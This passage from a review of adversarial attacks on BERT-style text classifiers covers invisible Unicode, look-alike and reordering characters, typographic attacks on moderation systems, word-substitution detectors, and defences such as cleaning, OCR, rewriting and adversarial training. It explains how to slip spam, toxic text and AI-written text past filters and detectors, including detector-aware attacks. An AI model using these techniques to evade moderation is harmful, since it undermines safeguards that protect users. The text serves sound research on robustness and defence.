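Pfründer and colleagues tested whether the rewrites were faithful by showing 349 other people a short summary of the events next to either an original or a rewritten story. These readers rated how realistically the story followed from the summary. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals, which is a much better result than any word-substitution attack achieved in the larger studies. The human attackers' rewrites did worse, and the researchers discarded the 70 with the lowest ratings.

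The test was also easier to pass because a three-sentence summary leaves out most of the details, so a rewrite can lose or invent details without lowering its rating. In one published example, the writer picks up her niece at nine in the morning, and the two decide to forget their diets and have waffles. Llama's version drops the time and the diets, and ends with a line about creating "lasting memories". It fits any short summary of the day, but the same omissions would materially change a witness statement or an insurance claim. The raters also did not say whether the text seemed machine-written, and the line about "lasting memories" might have made many readers suspect that it was.

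## Invisible and look-alike characters

It is hard to substitute words without changing a text's meaning or arousing suspicion. An encoding change easily avoids both problems because it alters the stored characters while the text on the screen looks the same or nearly the same.

### Stored characters and displayed text

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers called code points. Almost all software follows the Unicode standard, which assigns a code point to each letter, emoji and control character. To display text, software looks up the character for each code point, applies any control characters and draws the shapes that the font provides (Boucher, 2024, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*). A text classifier skips the last two steps. Its tokenizer works on the stored code points, so two texts that look identical can produce different tokens.

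Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit this gap with four kinds of change:

- An invisible character, such as the zero-width space, takes up no room on the screen.
- A look-alike, or homoglyph, is a different character with the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Cyrillic "а" in "meal".
- A reordering control makes software display characters in a different order from the stored one. Unicode includes these controls for documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. In one example, the screen showed "Send money to account 1234" but the stored digits were 4321, and a translation program put 4321 in its French version.
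- A deletion control, such as a backspace, removes a neighbouring character from the display but not from the stored text. It is harder to use, because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to submit the stored text directly.

All four can disrupt the split into tokens. If "meal" contains a Cyrillic letter, it no longer matches the token for "meal". The tokenizer then breaks the word into pieces around that letter or, if its vocabulary lacks the letter, replaces the whole word with a token for unknown words. Either way, the classifier loses the word's usual vector. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (Dilworth, 2026) cites research on detectors of AI-written text in which replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time. An attacker can also choose which words to damage. When *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used these changes against a BERT model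 that checks claims, the search often picked the names and main verbs on which the claim depended.

### Results with up to five changes

Boucher and colleagues allowed up to five changes per text. Their search starts with 32 random sets of changes and improves them over at most ten rounds, using only the model's output. In the first three tests below, the attack had to produce a label chosen in advance. The table gives the best result among the four kinds of change.

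| Model | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Textual entailment | 80.0% success with scores, 79.6% with labels only |
| BERT | Tagging names in news text | 90.2% success |
| DistilBERT | Recognising emotions | 79.2% success |
| IBM's toxicity model | Detecting toxic comments | Performance down by up to 75% |

The success rates include cases where the model already gave the target output before the text was changed. On entailment, the attack targeted each of the three labels in turn, and one of them was already the classifier's answer, so the rate started at about 33%. Without those cases, the attack's success rate would be about 70%. The same correction for the six emotion labels gives about 75%. An attack on the name tagger counted as successful if at least one token received the chosen tag, so a sentence that already contained a name of that type needed no change.

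Even after these corrections, the rates are high for so few changes. Hiding the classifier's scores made almost no difference on entailment. With ten changes, the attacks on RoBERTa were about as successful as five earlier attacks that make visible changes, including PWWS. An attacker can also add more invisible changes without making the text look worse, which is impossible with synonyms.

Boucher and colleagues used Unicode's lists to decide which characters look alike. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that replacing characters with visually similar ones affected human readers only mildly or not at all, but substantially lowered the performance of language models. Software can still reveal such changes. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), Wolff and Wolff noticed that the Google Docs spelling checker underlined some, but not all, of their altered words.

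### Why invisible characters had no effect on BERT

Invisible characters had no effect on the BERT tagger, the DistilBERT classifier or IBM's toxicity model. Boucher and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained such characters or because the tokenizer ignores them.

The tokenizer code that Google released with BERT supports the second explanation. Before splitting a text into tokens, it deletes every character that Unicode classes as a control or format character, apart from tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. The three zero-width characters in Boucher and colleagues' experiments are format characters. They never reach the model, so it makes no difference whether the training data contained them.

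The same code shows why the other three kinds of change still work. RoBERTa's tokenizer has no such cleaning step. It works on the bytes that encode each character and has a token for every possible byte, so it keeps every character. In the table, □ stands for an invisible character and ⌫ for a backspace. All four versions display as "good".

| Change | Stored text | What BERT's tokenizer splits | What RoBERTa's tokenizer splits |
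|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | go□od | good | go□od |
| Look-alike | gоod, with one Cyrillic "о" | gоod, with one Cyrillic "о" | gоod, with one Cyrillic "о" |
| Reordering | □doog□ | doog | □doog□ |
| Deletion | gox⌫od | goxod | gox⌫od |

BERT's cleaning step deletes the reordering controls but leaves the letters in their stored order. It deletes the backspace but keeps the letter the backspace was hiding. It keeps Cyrillic letters because they are ordinary letters.

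The lower-case version of BERT also removes accents, which undoes some look-alike substitutions. Wolff and Wolff reduced a RoBERTa detector's success at recognising AI-written text from 97% to 18% by replacing some of the letters "e" with "é". Lower-case BERT would have turned every "é" back into "e". ModernBERT, like RoBERTa, uses a tokenizer that works on bytes, so it may well be more exposed to invisible characters than the original BERT.

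### Commercial services

In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested invisible characters on twelve commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They inserted the characters into the negative words of 1,094 hateful tweets, without knowing the models behind the services. This changed the output of eleven services, eight of them severely.

The results varied widely across the four sentiment services. Inserting an invisible character between every two letters of the negative words lowered the median negativity score from 0.95 to 0.05 on Microsoft's service, from 0.92 to 0.13 on IBM's, and from 0.5 to 0.2 on Google's. Amazon's score stayed at 0.86.

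Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, was fairly resistant to invisible characters. Its median score fell only from 0.95 to 0.83, so it still rated a typical tweet as toxic. But Boucher and colleagues tried all four kinds of change on Perspective, using 50 toxic sentences, and found every system they tested was vulnerable to at least three of them, so Perspective's resistance to invisible characters evidently did not protect it against the rest. Both teams notified the companies, so the services may behave differently now.

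### Spam classifiers in 2026

The problem persists in more recent tests. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied spam filters for text messages. To check whether the changes survive delivery, they first sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact, but the sender's messaging app corrupted the reordering controls. The table gives the share of spam messages that each classifier caught.

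| Classifier | Unaltered | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, public model | 99.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| DistilBERT, public model | 97.7% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| BERT, public model A | 85.2% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| BERT, public model B | 78.3% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| BERT, trained by Salman and colleagues | 99.0% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| CNN | 85.5% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
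| Mezo, a phone app | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% |

RoBERTa had the largest drop under invisible characters, as expected from its tokenizer. It also caught exactly the same share of spam under both kinds of change, which suggests that it labels almost any text with unfamiliar characters as legitimate. Wolff and Wolff saw similar behaviour in their RoBERTa detector. When they replaced two common vowels with Cyrillic look-alikes throughout, it recognised only 0.26% of AI-written texts. They attribute this to the detector having learned what is typical of AI-written text and labelling everything else as human, even a mixture of alphabets that no person would write.

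The BERT that Salman and colleagues trained lost four points, and two public models lost about 20 each. These results are harder to explain, because BERT's standard tokenizer deletes zero-width characters. If the classifiers used that tokenizer and the attack inserted only zero-width characters, their results should not have changed. Some of the inserted characters may have fallen outside the categories that the tokenizer deletes, or the developers of the public models may have used different settings. A developer can't assume that a classifier is safe from invisible characters just because it is a BERT model.

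The BERT that Salman and colleagues trained still caught 96.4% of spam when they replaced letters with visible stand-ins, such as "0" for "o", but only 41.3% when they used look-alikes. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) found that stand-ins like "netw0rk", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase did not make a DistilBERT classifier accept any of their spam messages. The test was small and the changes were fixed in advance, so searching for effective changes might have succeeded.

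### Whether pre-training is to blame

Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters misled RoBERTa but had no effect on BERT. Both models were pre-trained to predict masked words, so that training does not explain RoBERTa's weakness. The difference comes from a few lines of code that run before the model.

Classifiers without pre-training also have this weakness. The LSTM and CNN in the table started from random word vectors, and the CNN lost more than half of its detections under both kinds of change. But look-alikes hurt Salman and colleagues' BERT far more than they hurt the LSTM, so pre-training gave no protection.

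Pajola and Conti made the cleanest comparison by training small sentiment networks that differed only in how they converted text into numbers. A network that processed whole words mistook 7% of negative tweets for positive ones before the attack and 38% after it. A network that processed single characters and discarded unknown ones made no more mistakes after the attack than before it. Since neither network was pre-trained, the difference must come from how they handled input.

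Pre-training has an indirect role because it ties the model to a tokenizer that developers can't easily change afterwards, and it exposes the model to few words that contain foreign letters. But developers can clean the text before it reaches any model.

Software can easily find invisible and look-alike characters, even though people don't notice them. A program can list the code point of every character and flag a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. This kind of check would not detect a word substitution, such as "decent" for "great".

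### Defences and their costs

Deleting invisible characters is the simplest defence. Pajola and Conti tested it on VADER, a widely used sentiment program, and the scores returned to their original distribution. A service can also reject messages that contain such characters, or classify the text both with and without them and treat different results as a sign of an attack. Before classification, the software can also carry out the deletions specified by deletion controls and put text with reordering controls into the order in which it appears on the screen.

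Look-alikes are the hardest to remove. A table could map each one to its usual counterpart, and the Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people may confuse, but Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping "a daunting task" because Unicode is so large. Unicode's standard normalisation, which many programs already apply, converts decorative bold letters to plain ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a proper letter of another alphabet.

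A developer can instead fine-tune the classifier on altered messages, which works best against changes that the developer has anticipated. When Salman and colleagues trained their BERT on every kind of change, it caught 99.5% of spam with look-alikes, up from 41.3%, and its accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. When they trained it only on invisible characters and visible insertions, it caught 79.7% of spam with look-alikes.

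One spam filter combined BERT with an LSTM and a simpler classifier, and blocked a message if any of the three classified it as spam. It caught 83.4% of spam containing look-alike characters without special training. It also raises more false alarms, because a mistake by any one classifier is enough to block a legitimate message.

The most general defence is to render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the model receives what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on an English–French translation model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 6.2% on unaltered text, because the OCR program sometimes misread it. A classifier's drop in accuracy could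 be smaller, since one misread word often does not affect the label. Rendering and reading every message takes computing time, however, and OCR programs are themselves open to attack, which is the subject of another paper listed in Boucher's thesis.

### Other languages and emoji

Pajola and Conti argue that zero-width characters can be deleted because normal English sentences don't contain them. But Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to separate parts of a word, such as a prefix from its verb, and deleting it joins letters that should stand apart. Several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to select the correct form of a letter. Multilingual BERT applies the same cleaning step as English BERT, so it loses these distinctions in ordinary text.

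Some emoji also depend on invisible characters. The astronaut emoji is a person and a rocket linked by a zero-width joiner, and removing the joiner splits it into two separate emoji. This will rarely matter for a spam filter, but it could matter for a program that passes the cleaned text on to readers.

Replacing look-alike characters from a table can do more damage. For example, a filter that maps Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble turns the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into "cop". A filter that rewrote all text in left-to-right screen order would also damage ordinary text. It would reverse every ordinary Hebrew word, because software stores Hebrew and Arabic in reading order but displays them from right to left.

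A more careful filter could flag only words that mix alphabets, which would leave Russian text alone and still catch "meal" spelled with one Cyrillic letter. But an attacker could write "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters, so the filter would also have to check whether each word uses the same alphabet as the text around it.

### Typographic changes that readers can see

A related attack also uses the gap between stored and displayed text, but it makes a message stand out to people and not to software. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) embed harmful words in harmless text and draw attention to them with spacing, highlighting, capitals or position. For example, the harmful words may run down the page, one per line, while each line is harmless when read from left to right.

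The layouts were chosen through a two-round user study. Participants first compared layouts by how easily they could recognise the harmful words. The second round measured recognition more closely, including whether people recovered all or only part of the message. An automated attack then tried the best layouts on thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services and openly available models. When the attack used three queries per text, people recognised over 86% of the messages and the systems detected fewer than 1%.

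The attack works only if readers notice the message, so these texts are not adversarial examples that people fail to notice. Readers may also recognise the message less often when they are scrolling through a website and have no reason to look for one. Still, the attack gets around most of the defences against encoding changes. The text uses ordinary letters and spaces, so a cleaning step has nothing to remove, and an OCR program that reads line by line would return the same innocent sentences.

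## Detecting changed words automatically

A filter for odd characters will not find a substituted word, because the word consists of ordinary letters. To catch it, a service needs a program that checks the words themselves for signs of alteration. According to the fourth premise, such programs miss the changes too.

Detectors generally give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered texts but also flags more unaltered ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered texts that the detector flags. Most studies set the threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 10%. At that rate, flagging texts at random would catch about 10% of the altered ones.

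### Unlikely words

Language models assign a low probability to clumsy substitutions such as "broke service", so the simplest detector uses a model such as GPT-2 to compute a text's perplexity and flags high values. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested this on texts that TextFooler had altered to mislead a BERT classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 76% of the altered AG News items, 49% of the IMDB reviews and 32% of the sentences in SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews.

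The result on long reviews is poor partly because perplexity averages over every word. Suppose an attack replaces six words with substitutes that are each a hundred times less likely than the original, and the probabilities of the other words stay the same. Perplexity doubles in a 40-word news item but rises by only 19% in a 160-word review, and ordinary reviews probably differ from one another by more than that.

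Substitutes chosen by a masked language model should be even harder to detect, because GPT-2 will usually rate them as fairly probable too. An attack such as BAE thus removes the signal that the perplexity test depends on. Consistent with this, the test caught only 31% of BAE's news items, 27% of its long reviews and 22% of its SST-2 sentences.

### Rare words

Attacks also tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that PWWS's substitutes in IMDB reviews were typically about twelve times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. Their detector reverses this tendency and watches what happens to the classifier's answer:

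1. It picks out the words in the text that occur less often in the training data than a chosen limit.
2. It replaces each of them with the most common of its WordNet synonyms and nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, if that word is more common than the one in the text.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions and flags the text if the probability of the original answer drops by more than a threshold.

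In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which a RoBERTa classifier labelled negative. The detector changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", and the classifier then labelled the review positive with 99.9% confidence.

This frequency test caught 76.4% of the IMDB reviews and 65.6% of the SST-2 sentences that PWWS had altered to mislead RoBERTa, with false-alarm rates of 9.3% and 11.4%. DISP, an earlier detector that uses BERT to find and restore changed words, caught 66.2% and 59.6%, with slightly more false alarms.

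The result has held up fairly well. *RedHerring Attack* re-tested the frequency test against PWWS on fourteen combinations of classifier and dataset, using equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. The test correctly classified 82% to 92% of the texts in thirteen combinations and 63% in the other. But PWWS takes its replacement words from a dictionary, which lists many rare ones. BAE uses the words BERT finds most probable for a gap, which are usually common, so the frequency test should also be weaker against BAE.

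### Traces in the classifier's own vectors

Even a fluent substitute word may be detectable from the classifier's internal vectors. To change the predicted class, it has to move the text's final vector across the boundary between two classes, and the vector may end up in a region where those of ordinary texts rarely lie.

Yoo and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It takes the vector z that the classifier computes just before its last layer and fits a normal distribution to the vectors of the training texts in each class k. The density at z is then given by

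log p(z | k) = −½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k) + constant

Here μ_k is the average vector of the class and Σ_k is its covariance matrix, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The density is low when z is far from the average in a direction where ordinary texts vary little. The detector flags texts with a low density.

A direct fit works poorly because the vectors have 768 dimensions, many of them nearly redundant, and a few outlying training texts distort the estimates. The detector therefore compresses the vectors to 100 dimensions and excludes outliers before fitting. For texts altered by TextFooler, these two steps raised the detection rate from 86% to 97% on IMDB and from 33% to 66% on SST-2.

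Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, look instead at how stable the classifier's answer is. They measure this in two ways:

- Model uncertainty: the detector runs the classifier ten times on the same text, switching off a random 20% of its internal units each time. It computes the variance of each class probability across the runs and averages over the classes.
- Data uncertainty: the detector makes 100 copies of the text, masks 10% to 40% of the tokens in each at random, and computes the average of 1 − p_y over the copies. Here p_y is the probability of the class that the classifier gave the complete text.

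For each measure, the detector works out what share of ordinary texts score at least as high. It multiplies the two shares and flags the text if the product is small. On texts altered by TextFooler, it caught 99% of AG News items, 79% of Yelp reviews and 67% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 96%, 72% and 63% for the density detector in the same experiment. But it has to run the classifier 110 extra times for each text.

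### A detector trained on replaced words

Pre-training can also help the defender. ELECTRA, a text encoder from 2020, learned to detect tokens that a small masked language model had replaced, and DeBERTaV3 later learned the same task. BAE also uses a masked language model to generate its substitutes, so ELECTRA's training included a very large number of similar replacements.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA as a detector without further training:

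1. ELECTRA estimates, for every token in the text, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks, and flags the text if the probability of the original answer changes by more than about 0.3.

In one example, TextFooler changed "its fraud squad chief was targeted" to "its hoax battalion leiter was targeted", and the classifier changed the story's label from science and technology to world news. ELECTRA flagged the three substitutes, along with other tokens. With them masked, the classifier labeled the story science and technology again, with a probability of 0.96.

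The third step matters because ordinary texts also contain unusual words. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are mostly names and rare terms, which seldom determine the label, so masking them changes little. An older detector masked the words that mattered most to the classifier. It raised more false alarms as it masked more words, because in an ordinary review those words express the verdict. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) also masks important words but measures how far the text's vector moves, on the theory that an attacker's words will move it further than naturally important ones.

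The replaced-token detector is cheap as well. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for the perplexity test.

### Detection rates by attack

Zhu and colleagues tested their detector and several older ones on a benchmark of altered texts from Yoo and colleagues. The table gives the share of these texts that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%. All the attacks targeted BERT classifiers. The word-deletion detector removes each word in turn and passes the changes in the classifier's output to a second classifier trained on known attacks.

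| Detector | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: PWWS | AG News: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: PWWS | IMDB: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |
| Word frequency | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% |
| Density | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Word deletion | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 97.6% | 92.5% | 95.9% |
| Replaced tokens | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

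The likelihood argument holds for tests that look for unlikely or rare words. On AG News, the perplexity test catches only a third as many of BAE's texts as TextFooler's, and the frequency test also does clearly worse against BAE. But the argument does not extend to detectors in general, so the fourth premise, as a general statement, is false for BAE on these texts. The density and word-deletion detectors score only a few points lower on BAE than on TextFooler, and on IMDB PWWS is harder for both to detect. The replaced-token detector catches all three attacks about equally often.

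None of these studies tested BERT-Attack, so its detectability remains unknown. Its texts had a much lower perplexity than TextFooler's, which suggests that the perplexity test would not detect them reliably. But BERT-Attack has looser similarity limits than BAE, which may make its changes easier to detect from the classifier's internal state.

Results on short sentences are the best evidence for the premise. On SST-2, Yoo and colleagues' density detector caught 66% of TextFooler's sentences but only 48% of BAE's, and Yin and colleagues' uncertainty detector caught 67% and 46%. However, BAE often changes the meaning, and a sentence with a new meaning may be ordinary for its new class. In one sentence that the uncertainty detector missed, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The classifier rightly switched to "negative", so the sentence was not an adversarial example.

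Yin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to relabel the altered sentences. Of the BAE sentences that the detector missed, 59.7% had changed sentiment, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. For TextFooler, the shares were 36.0% and 12.9%. Leaving out the sentences with a changed sentiment gives a fairer comparison. For BAE, the detection rate becomes

0.459 × 0.864 / (0.459 × 0.864 + 0.541 × 0.403) ≈ 65%

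The same calculation for TextFooler gives about 74%. If the relabelled sentences were representative, changed meanings therefore account for more than half of the original 21-point gap. Nine points remain, and the detector still misses about a third of BAE's genuine successes on short sentences.

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) make the likelihood argument about their own attack in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*. They adjust a masked language model until its output misleads a classifier, and they say that this makes the output hard to detect. For each attack, they trained an LSTM to separate altered texts from originals and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random altered text a higher score than a random unaltered one (guessing gives 0.5). On short requests to a dialogue system, the AUC was 0.43 for their attack and 0.86 for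 PWWS, which supports their claim. On SST-2, however, the two attacks were about equally detectable, with AUCs of 0.65 and 0.64 respectively. HotFlip, which uses gradients and no masked language model, was the hardest attack to detect on three of their four datasets. They attribute this to HotFlip's smaller changes.

Detection rates also vary between studies of the same detector. The density detector caught 72% of the Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but 96% in Zhu and colleagues'. A difference of a few points between detectors from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

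### Attackers who know about the detector

In the benchmark, the attacks are not designed to evade the detector, and they stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. The altered text therefore usually lies just across the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is not confident, which makes the text easier to detect. Yin and colleagues found that flagging texts where the classifier's highest class probability was low caught 95% of the AG News texts altered by TextFooler, almost as many as the density detector caught.

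They then continued the attacks until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9. The table shows how this affected detection of TextFooler's texts, again with a false-alarm rate of 10%. In each pair of figures, the ordinary attack comes first.

| Detector | AG News | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.1% / 83.3% | 45.7% / 49.9% | 31.2% / 41.9% |
| Density | 96.0% / 71.9% | 72.0% / 31.5% | 62.9% / 31.9% |
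| Uncertainty | 99.2% / 97.5% | 78.7% / 72.8% | 67.1% / 62.0% |

The density detector can lose half or more of its detections, so much of its original success depended on the attack stopping early. A random detector would catch only 10%, so Yin and colleagues are too harsh when they describe such results as worse than random guessing. But the longer attack is easy to carry out. It needs no access to the detector, and it barely lowered crowdworkers' ratings of whether the meaning survived, from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5 on SST-2.

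Perplexity becomes a better test when an attack continues past the boundary, probably because the attack has to change more words. An attack that uses a masked language model can offset much of this improvement. When BAE continued past the boundary on SST-2, perplexity caught 26% of its sentences and the density detector caught 20%. An attacker could therefore get most sentences past both checks, although many of them probably no longer have their original meaning. The uncertainty detector still caught 51%.

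Yoo and colleagues found a milder effect on IMDB. When TextFooler continued past the boundary, the density detector's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.947, and fine-tuning the classifier on 80 previously caught texts raised it to 0.956. They also approximated an attacker with full access to the model, who could keep changing words until the density looked normal. This attack defeated the density detector, but its texts contained more grammatical errors, had higher perplexity and were less similar to the originals. A service that combines several kinds of detector may therefore be harder to evade than one that relies only on the best one.

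Zhu and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who knows about it. Anyone can download ELECTRA, so an attack could discard every candidate word that ELECTRA marks as a replacement, just as existing attacks discard words that lower the similarity score. The detection rate would therefore probably be lower than 98% against a determined attacker. However, this filter might leave the attack with too few words to choose from. Attacks became much less successful when Mozes and colleagues restricted them to substitutes as common as the original words.

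An attacker can also try to make moderators distrust the detector. *RedHerring Attack* does this by inserting words that trigger an alarm while the classifier still gives the correct answer.

### False alarms when few texts are altered

Test sets usually contain about as many altered texts as unaltered ones, but on a real service nearly all messages are unaltered. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are altered. Its detector catches 90% of the altered messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 900 altered messages and 49,950 unaltered ones, so only 1.8% of the flagged messages are altered.

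In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of messages that are altered. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. That is less than a hundredth of the 10% used in most of these experiments, and a threshold that strict would also catch fewer altered texts. A detection rate of 98% in the benchmark therefore does not mean that a service could block every flagged message or have moderators read them all.

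False alarms do much less harm if the service responds by reclassifying a cleaned-up version of the message, which the frequency test produces as a by-product. In Mozes and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa classified 41.0% of the IMDB test reviews correctly after PWWS had attacked them, and 75.4% once the program had replaced the rare words. Replacing rare words in unaltered reviews lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDB, but by 1.8 points on SST-2.

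### Rewriting the text before classification

A service can also clean every text without first checking whether somebody has altered it. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a T5 model called ATINTER to do this. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and taught T5 to turn each altered version back into the original. They also trained it on the partly altered versions from each step of the attack, and on unaltered texts, which it learned to leave unchanged.

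The table gives the attack success rate against a BERT classifier, first without ATINTER and then with it.

| Texts | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 81.8% / 27.0% | 56.8% / 36.1% | 15.2% / 12.7% |
| SST-2 | 95.2% / 76.0% | 86.6% / 77.1% | 66.1% / 65.8% |
| MR | 89.3% / 78.9% | 81.3% / 73.6% | 61.6% / 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | 98.9% / 83.9% | 97.6% / 89.1% | 80.7% / 79.6% |

ATINTER greatly weakens TextFooler on news items but helps much less on short film reviews, and it has almost no effect on BAE. It lowers accuracy on unaltered texts by at most half a percentage point on these datasets. The test was harder than the detector benchmark because the attacks could query the classifier without limit while ATINTER was in place, and search for changes that survived the rewriting.

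Gupta and colleagues suggest that ATINTER does little against BAE because it was trained only on attacks from TextFooler, which chooses substitute words differently. If so, training on a masked model's substitutes might help. But some BAE attacks would still succeed, because no rewriting model could infer from "a bad sheen" that the reviewer originally wrote "bright".

A larger rewriter works better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, including two that can change individual characters, the attacks' success rate was 80% without a defence, 71% with the standard ATINTER and 54% with a three-billion-parameter version. Even the standard version is rather slow, at 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains part of the classifier, but a service can reuse it with other classifiers. The version trained on SST-2 with BERT reduced TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa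 from 95% to 75%, and against a BERT news classifier from 82% to 69%.

Machine translation is a ready-made alternative that needs no training on attacks. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) translated altered film reviews into Spanish, German or French and back into English. On average over six attacks, at least one of the three languages restored the classifier's correct answer for more than 66% of the reviews. A service that uses a single language would benefit less, since about half of TextFooler's reviews still fooled the classifier after translation through any one of them. BAE's texts fooled the classifier most often after translation and TextFooler's least often, the same order as with ATINTER.

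An attacker can prepare for translation too. Bhandari and Chen modified three attacks to translate each candidate text and keep only those that still misled the classifier. The modified attacks succeeded 60% to 75% as often as the originals. Keeping the language secret gave little protection. When TextFooler tested its texts with two of the three languages, 67% to 74% of those it kept also misled the classifier after translation through the third.

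## Training and certifying classifiers against changed words

Detectors and rewriting programs leave the classifier as it is, but a developer can also change it by fine-tuning it on altered texts, or by having it classify many damaged copies of each message and taking the most common answer. Some of these methods allow a program to prove that no change of up to a certain number of words will flip the answer.

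### Training on altered texts

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each text:

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(x′, y; θ) ]

Here A(x) is the set of altered texts that the classifier should withstand, and E is the average over the training texts x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the hardest part to compute. If every word in a 40-word text has eight permitted substitutes, A(x) contains 9^40 texts, or about 10^38. Developers therefore use an attack to find a bad version rather than the worst one. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the most common method is to attack a finished classifier, add the altered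 texts to the training data and train again.

Data augmentation takes less computation because it makes plausible changes without searching for harmful ones. Hauser and colleagues tested a version of it on BERT. For each training text, their program uses gradients to find the words that most affect the answer, skipping words like "the", and selects up to 40% of the text. It replaces each selected word with a random word whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.5 in TextFooler's table of word vectors. It chooses more distant neighbours more often, because attacks do too. BERT then trains on both versions of the text.

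The table gives TextFooler's success rate after each kind of training, and the time the training took.

| Training | AG News: attack success | AG News: hours | Yelp: attack success | Yelp: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation | 52.4% | 5.6 | 29.8% | 9.1 |
| TextFooler's output added once | 56.2% | 45.2 | 95.1% | 56.9 |
| New adversarial examples throughout | 34.5% | 160.3 | 59.5% | 107.9 |

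Augmentation worked better than adding TextFooler's output and took about an eighth of the time on AG News and a sixth on Yelp. It hardly changed accuracy on unaltered texts. Generating new adversarial examples throughout training worked best on AG News, but it took almost a week and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 94.6% to 92.8%. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues had to stop it early for lack of computing time. Adding TextFooler's output once did not help on Yelp. They suspect that Yelp reviews are too easy to attack to provide useful training examples, since 26% of the altered reviews differed from the original by only one or two words.

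Augmentation probably helps because it trains the classifier on the kinds of words that attacks substitute. In AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while its substitutes occurred a median of 18 times. BAE's substitutes had a median of only 4, although they come from BERT's predictions. BERT-Attack's substitutes were more common, with a median of 344, and augmentation did little against it on AG News, lowering its success rate only from 20.7% to 18.6%. On Yelp, however, the rate fell from 49.5% to 16.5%. These success rates are for a restricted version of BERT-Attack, with the same limit on word similarity as the augmentation.

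Training against one kind of change may not protect against another. When Salman and colleagues trained BERT on only a few kinds of altered spam, its performance on similar changes it had not seen was within 2.3 percentage points of a BERT trained on all of them. The training helped much less against look-alike characters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training on word swaps made these models more robust to other swaps, including those guided by a masked language model, but did not reliably help when an attacker inserted new content. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains.

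### Training on shifted word vectors

A faster kind of adversarial training changes the word vectors instead of the words:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(v(x) + δ, y; θ) ]

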